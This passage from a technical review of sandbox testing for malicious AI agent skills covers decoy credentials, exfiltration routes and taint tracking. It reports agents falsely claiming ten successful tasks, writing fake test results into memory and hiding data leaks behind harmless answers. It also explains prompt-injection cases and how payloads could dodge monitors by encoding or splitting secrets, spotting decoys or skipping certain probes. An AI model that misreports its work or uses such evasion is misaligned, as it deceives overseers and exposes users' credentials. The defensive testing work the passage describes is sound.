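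Redirected requests can mislead in a similar way. In the older coding test, the classifier sent the requests that looked most like hacking to another model, and Fable 5.1 answered the remaining 369 without a single successful attack. By the rule of three, this suggests a success rate below about 0.8%. But those 369 requests were not a random sample, so the bound may not hold for the attacks that matter most.

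For these reasons a tester usually learns more by changing something between runs than by repeating the same run. Ji and colleagues recommend repeated runs with differently worded requests and more varied, realistic environments. Changing the model also helps. The tester can estimate the detection rate of such a mixed series by running the same series on known malicious prompts, since no simple formula gives it.

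### Requests that lead the agent to the payload

A payload can fire only if the agent reaches it. If the weather skill kept its theft instruction in a separate file on marine forecasts, a question about tomorrow's weather in Oslo would never lead the agent to open that file. Such runs don't count as clean, however many times the tester repeats them. In its browser test, Anthropic avoided this problem by selecting environments in which the model always encountered the attack. A tester of unknown prompts can't do that in advance, but can check the log afterwards to see which parts of the skill the agent opened, then write new requests aimed at the unopened parts.

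SkillVetBench, a testing framework built by Hossain and colleagues, uses several requests for each skill. The researchers wrote five for each of six skills. The requests for a skill that works with the social network Xiaohongshu included publishing a note, finding trending posts, analysing comments and comparing accounts. All the requests resemble what a real user might ask for and don't explicitly authorise actions beyond the task. Together they exercise far more of the skill than one request could.

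The framework also uses adversarial prompts, in which the person typing tries to misuse the skill. These show what an outsider could do with the skill, rather than what it does to a user who makes an innocent request. They are useful for finding careless skills, such as one that leaves a token in the context for anybody to ask for. Harmful behavior under these prompts is weak evidence of malice, because the harmful instruction came from the tester.

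The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse in the published results. Hossain and colleagues ran four skills with GPT-3.5-turbo as the test agent and collected 261,891 lines of log. In the most serious case, an adversarial session with the Xiaohongshu skill led the agent to overwrite the skill's SKILL.md with hostile text, schedule ten recurring jobs at one-minute intervals, and write made-up test results into its permanent memory. This shows that the skill and agent together were easy to abuse, but not that the skill's author intended any of it.

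GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, was a poor choice for most of the study's aims. It is cheap, and an old model with weak defences may well trigger payloads that a newer one would resist. But its mistakes are hard to distinguish from the skills' behaviour. While using a skill for managing other skills, the agent confused the legitimate registry, clawhub, with a similarly named software package, clawdhub, and installed the package. A current model might not have done so. In another case, a browser skill lacked a program it needed, yet all ten tasks were reported as successful. A tester who trusted those reports would have counted ten clean runs, even though the skill never worked.

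The size of the log doesn't show how strong the evidence is either. The researchers linked about 45,000 logged events to attacks, nearly all of them privilege abuse or supply-chain attacks, but their summary lists 13 findings for the four skills. A stuck agent can fill a log by itself. In one session, the agent kept trying to install skills after the user had disconnected. Counts of separate behaviours, and of the skills that show them, would be more informative.

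Another case in the same paper, which used a Claude Sonnet model and an ordinary request, is more convincing. The skill, called update, was presented as a daily tool for keeping other skills current. The tester asked the agent to check for outdated skills and mentioned that the machine ran Linux. Over about 30 minutes, the agent made at least 22 tool calls and tried to install an unrelated trading program called polymarket. The installation passed its checksum test but stopped because the system required an administrator's password. The agent kept trying other steps for another seven minutes.

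In this case the tester had asked for nothing harmful, so the request doesn't explain the behaviour. The case also shows that a detail of the sandbox can decide the outcome, since the paper notes that many automated build systems don't ask for that password. It doesn't show whether another model would have done the same, or whether this one would do it again.

### Instructions created during the run

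Some skills contain no readable harmful instructions when the test begins. Ji and colleagues built such skills using a method they call self-extracting packing. They compressed the whole malicious skill into an archive, placed it in a folder that scanners ignore, and wrote a harmless-looking SKILL.md to take its place. The new SKILL.md tells the agent to run a small decoding script and then continue with WORKFLOW.md. The script creates that file only when it runs, and the file contains the original malicious instructions.

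To test such a skill, the agent has to run the decoder and act on its output. SkillDetonate ensures the second step with a mechanism called closure lift. A skill's "closure" is the set of files it arrived with plus any files it creates in its own folder during the run. SkillDetonate's file layer watches that folder. When a new file appears with an extension that marks it as written instructions, such as .md, the system feeds its contents back into the same agent session, as though they had been in the skill from the start.

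Ji and colleagues measured the effect of closure lift by switching it off and repeating the test on 150 malicious skills in each of three forms. Detection fell from 95.3% to 30.0% for packed skills and from 96.7% to 96.0% for skills with disguised wording, and stayed at 98.0% for the original skills. Closure lift thus accounts for most of the system's success with packed skills and makes little difference to the other two forms. False alarms were slightly more common with it, at 2.0% of harmless skills against 0.7%, but this is a difference of only two skills out of 150.

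The drop to 30% suggests that the test agent often ran the decoder and then didn't act on the new file, although SKILL.md told it to. Closure lift makes the agent more thorough than it would be on its own, so the test may exaggerate the danger to a user whose agent would have stopped early. The same paper gives a reason to doubt that real agents would stop early, though. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given ordinary, useful skills packed in the same way, both completed about as many tasks as before. Their results would probably have suffered if they hadn't followed the unpacked instructions, at least on tasks that depended on the skill.

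The lift, as defined, would not trigger if a skill wrote its next instructions outside its own folder, or under an extension that the system does not recognise as text. It also would not trigger if a script printed the instructions to the screen without saving them. The agent might follow them anyway, but the test would then depend on the agent's own behaviour again.

### Instructions that the agent reads and ignores

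SkillDetonate missed about one in eight of the real malicious skills in their original form. Ji and colleagues classified the causes of all the misses on real skills. In most cases, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out. Sometimes it declined to download and run a program, and sometimes it judged that a condition in the instruction had not been met. Other misses occurred because a resource was missing, such as a working server run by the attacker, and a few because the skill ran past the 15-minute limit.

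The paper treats the first cause as a limit of natural language and none of the three as a flaw in the detector's design. Better monitoring would not have helped, since there was nothing to record. But this distinction matters little to someone relying on the verdict, because the test agent is part of the detector, and the detector would have caught more of the skills with a model that followed more of the instructions.

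Ji and colleagues propose building such a model. Their "force-execution agent" would be fine-tuned to carry out every branch of a skill's written instructions, including those an ordinary agent would refuse or consider irrelevant. The idea comes from malware analysis, where some tools force a program through branches it would normally enter only with particular input or on a particular machine. Forced execution could also help detect payloads that wait for the right conditions. The researchers have not built the agent, so nobody knows how many of the attacks they missed it would catch.

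It would face difficulties that the malware tools do not. A program's branches are explicit in its code, but what counts as following a sentence such as "if the user seems to be an administrator, also collect the logs" depends on how the model interprets it. Some instructions also exclude one another, so the tester would need a fresh sandbox for each combination.

False alarms are the larger worry. Legitimate skills contain branches for rare situations, such as deleting all local data when the user uninstalls a program, or printing a full configuration file when a connection fails. A forced agent would take these branches without the circumstances that justify them, and the record could look like sabotage or a leak. After a finding from a forced run, the tester should therefore create the stated condition and run the skill again with an ordinary agent that decides for itself. If the payload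 fires again, that is evidence of what would happen to a user, and even if it doesn't, the tester knows which lines of the skill to read.

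## Decoy credentials and the recognition of leaked secrets

When a payload succeeds, the tester still has to notice that a secret has leaked. A decoy credential makes this much easier because the tester chose the string and can search for it, whereas an unknown key is hard to distinguish from the many harmless strings that also look random.

Security teams used decoys long before agents existed. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake key, so any use suggests a break-in. Tracebit, a company that works on such decoys, reports in its guide *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* that a planted Amazon key exposed the intruders at CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software.

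### Making and planting a decoy

Each decoy should be unique so that a match has only one explanation. Chen and colleagues put a different marker in the fake credentials for each skill, which let them trace a leak to one skill and one round of testing. Tracebit also recommends a separate decoy for every location. In the weather test, the tester could put one fake cloud key in the settings file and another in an environment variable. Whichever key reached the outside address would show where the payload had found it.

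A decoy should also be worthless to a thief. Most are strings that no provider ever issued. The security company Dreadnode, whose method appears in *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, generates strings that begin with DN-CANARY and end with a random part. Other decoys are real keys with no permissions. Tracebit advises adding an explicit rule that denies these keys all access, because a policy elsewhere may still grant access to a key that has no permissions of its own.

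Chen and colleagues planted their decoys in environment variables, the configuration files a skill refers to, and the arguments its documentation specifies. The location affects what the monitors can detect. Opening a file leaves a record in the file log, but reading an environment variable does not, as Li et al. (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. Unless another monitor covers such reads, the tester learns of the theft only when the value turns up somewhere else.

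Decoys can also be placed in the model's context, as in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026), which leaves the real credentials with the software that runs the agent's tools. This arrangement suits tests of emails and web pages, because an injected request for "any keys you have seen" can succeed without file access.

Decoys catch little if they are placed where the payload is unlikely to reach them. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, ran an attacking agent against a mock database service that exposed its real key on a debugging page. The decoys were in a backup file and an outdated interface. In both sessions with decoys, the agent took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a decoy, and a smaller model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. These were small models attacking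 a single target, and in the second experiment the task named the pages to visit. Even so, a sandbox's fake cloud key belongs at the standard path where Amazon's tools keep credentials, because thieves look there.

### Three ways to raise an alarm

The simplest way to detect a leak is to search everything the agent produces for the decoy. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, planted fake passwords for 406 attack tasks and searched nine places for them, including the agent's replies, its outgoing messages, its long-term memory, the files it wrote and the platform's log. All three agent platforms they tested masked recognisable credentials in the text shown to people but wrote the same values unmasked to the log file.

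A second alarm checks network traffic for the decoy in messages to outside addresses. Dreadnode runs a collector, a server that receives stolen decoys and records their arrival. In a sandbox, the relay or stand-in service that receives the payload's message can serve as the collector.

Both alarms depend on matching text, and small mistakes in the matching let secrets through. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a filter that blocked messages containing any complete line of a secrets file. Such a line usually has a name and a value, as in "API_KEY=" followed by the key, and two attacks got past the filter by sending only the value. In another experiment, the researchers' own leak detector missed three encoded secrets that they later recovered by decoding. A tester should therefore decode the text and then search for the bare value. Dreadnode decodes three common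 encodings (base64, hexadecimal and URL encoding), but an attacker can use a different one. Marking data at its source and following it through each change removes the need to guess the encoding.

The third alarm comes from the service that the key belongs to, so it requires a live decoy rather than an invented key. A live Amazon decoy has no permissions, but Amazon records attempts to use it. This alarm can go off days after the test, when the thief tries the key, even if the sandbox's monitors missed the theft.

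However, Amazon's activity log has gaps. For instance, it doesn't record downloads of stored files unless the owner turns on extra logging. Amazon separately records when each long-term key was last used. Thinkst, which runs a popular decoy service, began comparing the two records and raising an alarm when a key's last use was more recent than any use in the log, as it explained in *A "Safety Net" for AWS Canarytokens* (2022). Temporary Amazon keys have no last-used record and expire within 36 hours, so a thief who waits two days to use one triggers no alarm.

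### Recognising secrets by pattern

A decoy credential can reveal only its own theft. It doesn't help when an author has left a real password in a skill's code, or when the agent logs in during the test and receives a new token. To find such secrets, testers use scanners that flag likely credentials.

Scanners recognize leaked secrets mainly by patterns, which are rules about a credential's beginning, length and permitted characters. Many Amazon key identifiers, for example, start with AKIA. Scanners often add an entropy check, which measures how evenly a string uses its characters. The entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the distinct characters in the string, where p is each character's share of the string. A string of eight identical letters scores 0 bits, and one of 16 different characters scores 4. Random keys score high, but so do file fingerprints and compressed images, while a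 password like "sunshine" scores low. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that generic patterns and entropy checks caused false alarms, and that faulty patterns caused tools to miss secrets.

A tiny fault in a scanner's pattern can stop it from matching a credential. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated fake credentials from a scanner's own patterns and placed them in 12 settings, such as a quoted string, a web address or a configuration file. In ten settings the right pattern matched at least 99.76% of the time. But when the credential ended in a hyphen, which five of the patterns allowed, the rate fell to 52%. Those patterns required a "word boundary" after the credential, and a hyphen followed by a quotation mark doesn't count as one.

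Mishra's scanner would silently miss any key to the email service SendGrid that ends in a hyphen, which is about one key in 64. The widely used scanner Gitleaks accepted only certain characters after a credential, which caused misses for six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect. Mishra also ran the first scanner on 292,527 lines of real code, where it reported ten secrets, all of them false alarms. With only ten credential types to compare, no scanner was significantly better than another at finding secrets.

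Language models can reduce the false alarms. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model trained for the task reached an F1 score of 0.985 on 3,000 strings, half of them real secrets. But every string had already matched a pattern, so the result doesn't show whether the model would find secrets that the patterns miss.

Searching for a known decoy avoids most of these problems. The search needs no rule about what a key looks like or what may follow it, and a long random string almost never appears by coincidence. A sensible tester uses decoys to detect theft during the run and pattern matching to find secrets that nobody planted.

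### The chance of catching a theft

Sometimes real credentials and decoys sit side by side, as on a working machine or in a sandbox that holds the key for the model provider. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for this case. Suppose there are m real credentials and k decoys, and a thief takes one at random. The chance that it is a decoy is k/(m + k). Let β be the detector's miss rate, the probability that it fails to recognise a decoy that has leaked. Then

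Pr(detect) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

With 2 real credentials, 8 decoys and a miss rate of 5%, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Ten more decoys would raise it to about 0.86, but no number of decoys can raise it above 0.95, because the detector would still miss one leak in 20. In a sandbox that holds only decoys, the chance is 0.95 even with a single decoy. Removing the two real credentials therefore improves detection more than adding ten decoys, and it also removes the risk of leaking a real credential.

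Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption, not a security theorem. It assumes that the thief cannot tell real keys from fake ones and has no preference among them. If a note beside one key identifies it as the working database password, the thief can take that one and the decoys are useless. The payload in the weather skill also breaks the assumption because it targets the cloud key. The tester needs a decoy in that exact place, and the other seven do not help.

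The formula also applies only to the theft of a single credential, whereas many payloads take everything they find. A thief who takes two of the ten credentials at random gets at least one decoy in 44 cases out of 45, and a thief who takes three always does. The miss rate still applies, and the theft of several decoys may not reduce it much, because if the payload encodes everything it took in a form the detector cannot read, the detector misses all the decoys.

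The formula assumes that a theft has occurred, so the tester must also allow for payloads that don't fire. If a payload fires in 30% of runs, a sandbox with only decoys and a 5% miss rate catches it in 28.5% of runs. Over nine runs, the payload has a 96% chance of firing at least once. The chance of catching it is about 95% if the detector's misses are independent from run to run, but only about 91% if it misses the same encoding every time.

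The 5% value for β is only an example, and the true rate depends heavily on the attack. In a small test of their decoys, Chauhan and Revankar detected 99% of single leaked decoys. On a larger mixture of public attacks, a detector that searched the model's text for decoys caught 30% and raised no false alarms. The two figures measure different things, because an attack in the larger test could succeed without a decoy appearing in readable form. The prototype also ignored the arguments that an agent passes to its tools, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. This would be especially damaging for skills, because a payload can post a key to an outside address without the key appearing in the agent's reply.

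The same paper describes DP-HONEY, a method for making realistic decoys. For each credential format, it counts how often one character follows another in a collection of real examples. It adds random noise to the counts, then uses them to generate new strings with similar character sequences. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one real credential can influence the result. This protects the owners of the real examples, but the authors stress that it doesn't prove the decoys look real. They propose checking realism separately, with statistical tests and a neural network trained to tell decoys from real credentials.

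The small test mentioned above measured only decoy detection, with perfect precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and perfect recall. The researchers then added conformal calibration, which sets the alarm threshold from the detector's scores on harmless text so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. This removed the need to tune the threshold by hand and left the other results almost unchanged. Calibration works only if later text resembles the calibration text, and an attacker has good reason to make it differ. An exact search for a known decoy needs no threshold, so calibration is useful mainly for partial or altered matches.

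### Credential leaks in 17,022 skills

Chen and colleagues relied on decoys to find the 520 leaking skills. They drew a stratified random sample of 10% from all 170,226 skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026.

Running all 17,022 skills would have taken too long, so the researchers filtered the sample in two steps. They first searched for words and key formats connected with nine kinds of credentials, which eliminated 8,343 skills. They then kept a skill if either its text or its code met certain criteria. The text qualified if it mentioned a credential within about three sentences of a verb such as "send" or "store", or contained phrases typical of prompt injection or social engineering. The code qualified if it passed a credential directly to a function that sends, prints or saves data. The text check kept 309 skills and the code check 2,958, for a total of 3,156 without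 duplicates.

The team ran each of these skills in its own container, with Claude Code as the test agent and a 120-second limit, and recorded network activity, system calls, file activity and printed output. They ran every skill three times with an ordinary request and three times with hostile content in the material it processed, such as a web page containing an instruction to output the API key. A skill went on to manual review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.

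Three researchers then independently judged the remaining 1,427 skills by comparing each skill's behavior with its documentation. They agreed closely, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The table groups their verdicts by the kind of run in which a skill showed signs of a leak.

| Signs of a leak | Skills | Harmless | Careless | Malicious |
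|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hostile runs only* | 237 | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| In ordinary and hostile runs | 91 | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| In ordinary runs only | 1,099 | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| Total | 1,427 | 907 | 437 | 83 |

*Includes skills that showed signs in one of the three ordinary runs.

Harmless skills that had declared the transmission and needed it make up 83% of the third row. The first row is open to doubt because the testers supplied the hostile content, and the study describes no runs with the same content but without a skill. Some of those 237 leaks may reflect the agent's weakness more than a fault in the skill.

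The 520 affected skills are 3.1% of the sample, which is probably an underestimate. Nobody ran the 13,866 skills that the filter removed. The code check could not follow a secret that a program copied into another variable before sending it, and it fully covered only Python and JavaScript. A skill that waited more than two minutes before leaking would also have gone undetected.

The 520 skills contained 1,708 separate issues, 1,371 in careless skills and 337 in malicious ones. Printed credentials account for 1,007 issues, which is 73.5% of those in careless skills and 59% of the total. Chen and colleagues usually apply the 73.5% correctly to issues in careless skills, but one passage mistakenly applies it to all issues. Printed credentials affected 352 of the 437 careless skills, or 81%.

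Printed output exposed credentials in 394 of the 520 skills, while 68 sent them to an attacker. One skill for Google's office software, for example, printed both of the tokens it received at login. Printed text goes into the model's context, so these leaks stay inside the agent at first, and a tester who watches only for messages to outsiders will miss most of them.

Another headline figure in the paper, 89.6%, is the share of 520 skills that leaked something at runtime (466), although the summary presents it as the share of leaked credentials that are immediately exploitable. The other 54 skills had passwords written into their code and showed no runtime leak. That is hard to reconcile with the method, since skills reached manual review only if they showed signs of a leak in the sandbox.

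Hardcoded passwords appeared in 107 skills. In 72% of these cases, the project's history mentioned an AI coding assistant, but without the same figure for clean skills, this doesn't show that the assistants made hardcoded passwords more likely. Deleted passwords survived in more than 50 independent copies of the projects, so the safe remedy is to revoke them.

### Reading a decoy and sending it

Contact with a decoy doesn't prove that a skill is malicious, because agents routinely read configuration files, often for good reasons, and a search through a folder opens every file in it. Singh and Srinivasa allowed their agent to read the secret file and counted a leak only when the secret reached a destination. Li and colleagues, who built SkillSentry, similarly treat contact with a decoy as "only an observation". They find harm only when the skill has caused a completed effect that its advertised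 purpose doesn't cover.

Even using a decoy doesn't prove bad intent. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating such use as strong but not conclusive evidence and responding reversibly. Security tools also set off decoys. The scanner TruffleHog checks whether a key works by trying it, so a skill that used TruffleHog to look for exposed passwords could trigger every live decoy in the sandbox.

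Sending a key is stronger evidence than reading it, because the tester can compare the recipient with the skill's description. If the agent reads the cloud key but doesn't send it, the case is harder to judge. The agent didn't need that key for the forecast, but it may have been looking for the weather key. The tester should find out what prompted the read and check whether a blocked connection or a dead server prevented the agent from sending the key.

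### Decoys that look fake or fail to work

A label such as DN-CANARY makes a decoy easy to find and clean up afterwards, but a payload can avoid the decoy by skipping any string that contains "canary". Niu and colleagues used similar labels, with passwords beginning CANARY_DB_PASS. This did little harm in a benchmark whose attacks the researchers wrote, but a real attacker could exploit it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a hacking agent that correctly identified honeypots, which are entire fake systems, in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs and in 19% without the list. Instead of labels, testers can use random strings in the provider's format and keep a list of them outside the sandbox.

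A decoy in the right format may still be recognisable as fake. Weinberg (2026) argues in *PHANTOM* that decoys made from templates are easy to spot because they don't fit their surroundings, as when a key for a payments company comes with a generic user name. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Weinberg's system inserts the organisation's name and services into each decoy, and the scoring program awards points for exactly those words. The reported "human acceptance" of 100% comes from the same program, and no people took part. The system's Amazon key identifiers are also in the wrong format, with 21 characters instead of 20.

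Live decoys can also be recognized. An Amazon key identifier contains the number of the account that issued it, which anyone can decode without contacting Amazon. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, sampled about 500 decoys from Thinkst's free service and found that they came from about half a dozen accounts. TruffleHog now checks keys against a list of those accounts. A payload could do the same and not use the decoy, and the tester would see a clean run. Testers can avoid the list by issuing decoys from their own account, but the account number should also match any other account numbers planted in the sandbox.

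Some payloads may test a key before stealing it. An invented key fails, but a live Amazon decoy passes the simplest test, which is looking up the key's owner, because Amazon allows this even for keys with no permissions. SkillDetonate returns markers in place of file contents to help it follow the data, but these don't look like keys, so a payload that checks the format might discard them.

Failed logins also distort tests of harmless skills. If the weather service rejects the fake weather key, the agent cannot get a forecast. It may then print its settings to find the fault, which puts a decoy in the model's context, or search the machine for another key, which is recorded as a suspicious read. Neither would happen to a real user with a working key. Conversely, a skill that prints a token only after a successful login will appear safe if the login never succeeds. For services that a skill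 legitimately needs, the tester should therefore provide a stand-in that accepts the decoy, or a disposable real account with nothing in it.

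## Watching what leaves and tracing it to its source

A decoy credential exposes a theft only if a recorder covers the route it leaves by. An agent has many routes out, and no single recorder covers them all. A recorder on the right route may still capture a message that nobody can read, because the payload encoded or encrypted the secret first. Testers therefore monitor the routes out and also try to trace data forward from the file or setting where the agent found it.

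### Ways out of an agent

The simplest way for data to leave is in the agent's reply, which is enough for an attacker who is talking to the agent. The conversation transcript contains every reply. An attacker outside the conversation needs another route. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) lists the usual ones, including web requests, name lookups, emails, posts on sites such as GitHub, and links that the victim clicks.

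An agent usually sends emails and posts through one of its tools. The data are in the tool's arguments, the values the model supplies with each call, and a tool log records these in readable form. But the log covers only what the agent's own software handles. When the agent runs a script, the log shows the command that started the script and its printed output, but not the messages the script sends.

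A script can put stolen data in the body of a web request or in the web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If anything loads an address on the attacker's site with a secret appended, the attacker can read the secret in the site's log.

The request doesn't have to come from the agent. If a reply contains an image, the chat program may load it automatically. McHugh cites EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that used an image this way. Messaging apps also fetch links to build previews. The security company PromptArmor warns that these previews can leak data as soon as the agent posts a link, before anybody clicks it, and that OpenClaw is exposed by default when used through Telegram. Because the chat program or the messaging company's servers make these requests, recorders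 inside the sandbox may not capture them. The tester has to look for suspicious links in the transcript or add a program to the sandbox that loads images and previews as a real chat program would.

Data theft through name lookups is easy to overlook. Before a computer connects to a website, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numerical address. A payload can look up a name that begins with the secret and ends with the attacker's domain. The lookup eventually reaches the attacker's server for that domain, so the payload doesn't need a web connection. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden path out of the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. One malicious prompt could have made an ordinary conversation leak messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the path used DNS requests, that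 OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. A testing sandbox that blocks web traffic but still answers name lookups can leak data the same way.

The table shows which recorder captures the contents of a leak on each route. A packet capture is a copy of network traffic, and a decrypting proxy is a relay that can read encrypted web traffic.

| Way out | Where the contents are readable | What other recorders show |
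|---|---|---|
| Reply to the user | Transcript | Packet capture: encrypted traffic to the model's provider |
| Email or post through a tool | Tool log | System calls: a connection, without the text |
| Web request from a script | Decrypting proxy | Packet capture and system calls: destination and amount of data |
| Name lookup | Packet capture | Decrypting web proxy: usually nothing |
| Image or link preview | Transcript, which contains the address | Recorders inside the sandbox: nothing, if the chat program fetches it elsewhere |

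### Reading encrypted traffic

A decrypting proxy poses as the destination, decrypts and records each message, then encrypts it again and passes it on. Programs accept the proxy only if the tester has installed its certificate (a digital document that identifies a server) in the sandbox. Some programs accept only one specific certificate, so they won't connect through the proxy. A payload can also check who issued the certificate and do nothing if the issuer is unexpected.

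Another way is to read the data inside the sandboxed machine, before encryption. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor that does this with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, pre-checked programs in the kernel. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also uses eBPF. It attaches probes to OpenSSL and BoringSSL, two common encryption libraries, and copies outgoing data just before encryption and incoming data just after decryption. It needs neither a proxy nor a change to the agent's code. A program that includes its own encryption code, as programs written in Go normally do, would bypass these probes.

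AgentSight and AgentLoupe are both mainly meant to connect what the model wrote with what the machine then did. A system-call monitor records that a program opened a connection, but the reason appears only in the transcript, which doesn't record the connection itself. AgentLoupe assigns a number to each new prompt and the exchange that follows, then attaches that number to the resulting processes, files and connections. In one test, the agent wrote a script and added it to the system's hourly schedule. The scheduler later started the script, which opened a connection that would have given an attacker control of the machine. AgentSight follows only the agent's own process and its descendants, so it could not have linked the scheduler's action to the agent. AgentLoupe found the number on the script file and traced the connection back to the original request.

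The recording slowed three ordinary tasks by 4.5% to 8%. The evidence for its accuracy is weaker, consisting of two case studies. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often their labels spread too far or get lost.

### Leaks behind a harmless answer

The transcript is the easiest record to read, but it can be the most misleading. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it misses. The researchers put an invented secret in the context of an agent based on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled.

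The instruction was in one of four places: the page's title, its description for search engines, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret either in one request or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%), but never in the 120 control runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the runs where it made contact, its final answer was harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed those attacks. A simple list of outside connections would have revealed every attack.

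The 423 runs include any in which a request reached the server, even if it carried no secret. When the instruction asked for a single request, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and the first request contained sensitive data 97% of the time. When the instruction asked for the secret to be sent in four pieces, the agent made contact in 185 of 240 runs, but the first request contained part of the secret only 26% of the time. The researchers also report 16% for the first three requests together, which contradicts their own definition, because a leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three. Splitting the secret clearly made the attack less reliable, but these figures don't show how often it still succeeded.

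The set-up also favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the model was small, and its instructions explained how to make a web request. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how often current agents would obey. The finding about harmless answers is more likely to apply to them, because a model can call a tool without mentioning it in its answer.

### Why searching for the secret is not enough

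Once a recorder has captured a message, the tester can search it for the decoy, but a plain search fails if the payload has encoded it. Base64, a common way to write arbitrary data in letters and digits, converts three characters at a time, so one or two extra characters at the front can change everything after them. The word "cat" becomes Y2F0, but "a cat" becomes YSBjYXQ=, which doesn't contain Y2F0. A tester who searches for the encoded decoy can therefore miss it when it follows a short label. Decoding the whole message would reveal the decoy, unless the payload had also compressed the data or encrypted it with a key the tester doesn't have.

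Splitting the decoy across messages means that no single message contains the whole decoy. It also defeats filters that look for random-looking strings. Lan and colleagues tried a filter that blocked values if they were longer than ten characters and had an entropy above 4 bits. A four-character piece is too short for this filter, and its entropy cannot exceed 2 bits.

Their results for such filters are hard to interpret. The attack succeeded every time without a filter. When the researchers added one that looked for words such as "password" and "token" in web addresses, no run leaked anything, even though the filter triggered in only 23% of runs. They suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret, but then the secret should have passed through the filter and reached the server.

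Before ChatGPT's agent loads an address automatically, OpenAI's system looks for that exact address in an index of public web pages, compiled without access to any user's conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's private data, so the check works without recognising the secret. If the address isn't in the index, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. OpenAI prefers this to a list of trusted sites, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. In a sandbox, the same check could help a tester pick out the unusual requests in a long log. It would miss data in the body of a request, and it would also flag many harmless requests, such as searches, because nobody has used their addresses before.

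### Following a marker through the model and the machine

Taint tracking follows data from its source. The tester labels sensitive data when a program first reads it. The tracker copies the label whenever a program copies or transforms the data, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a forbidden destination. If a program reads a key, compresses it and saves the result, the new file has the label even though a search of the file would not find the key.

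The method is decades old, but when it is applied to agents, part of the data's path runs through a language model, often on a provider's servers, where the tracker can't follow it. In SkillDetonate, Ji and colleagues get around this by never giving the model the secret.

A virtual file system intercepts the agent's requests for files on the disk. It returns files in the skill's own folder unchanged, including any that the skill creates during the run. If the agent asks for a file on a list of sensitive ones, such as login keys, it receives a new marker like #data1, and the system records which file the marker stands for. Any other file appears not to exist.

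The model treats the marker as the contents of the file. If #data1 later appears in a command that the agent writes, the value came from the key file, since the marker exists nowhere else. The tracker can therefore trace the value by searching for a short string, without examining the inside of the model.

The search depends on the model copying the marker intact. A payload could ask the agent to write the file's contents backwards, and the search would then find nothing in the agent's command. Ji and colleagues' claim that a label cannot be lost on its way through the model is therefore too strong.

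Outside the model, SkillDetonate uses eBPF to record the system calls for every read, write and program start, and builds a graph that connects files and processes. If a process reads a labelled file, every file it writes afterwards gets the label too. The tracker doesn't look at the bytes, so it still works when data is encoded, compressed or encrypted. SkillDetonate also labels individual values inside a process, to catch a program that reads a secret, encodes it and sends it without saving a file.

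The graph rule is simple but crude. A backup program that reads one labelled file and then copies a hundred others would pass the label to all hundred.

### The two rules, applied to the weather skill

SkillDetonate applies two rules to these labels and records to produce findings. Under the confidentiality rule, data from the listed sensitive files must not reach any outside address that the tester hasn't approved. The integrity rule limits changes to the machine. Once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to approved folders, such as the skill's own. The rule also forbids installing, downloading or running a program from an untrusted source.

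Suppose the tester approves the weather service and the model's provider as destinations, and lists the cloud key file as sensitive. The agent fetches the forecast for Oslo, which breaks neither rule. It then follows the setup note, opens the key file and receives the marker #data1. When the agent posts #data1 to the outside address, the system reports a confidentiality violation because the marker shows that the data came from the key file and the address isn't on the approved list.

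A more careful attacker might keep the model from seeing the key. The setup note could tell the agent to run a script that compresses the key file and saves the result, which another program then uploads. Neither the key nor its marker would appear in the conversation, but the graph would still show a path from the key file through the script, the compressed file and the uploading program to the outside address, so the finding would be the same.

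If the note instead told the agent to install a helper program, as the ClawHavoc skills did, no secret would need to move during the test, but the integrity rule would catch the installation.

Both rules depend on the tester's lists. If the weather service's own key is on the sensitive list and the tester forgets to approve the service, a normal forecast request breaks the confidentiality rule. A skill that saves the forecast in the user's documents folder, as the user asked, breaks the integrity rule unless the tester approved that folder. The rules don't use the skill's description, so somebody has to read it and work out which addresses and folders the skill needs. A payload can also send data to any approved address or folder without raising an alarm.

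### What tainting adds to the results

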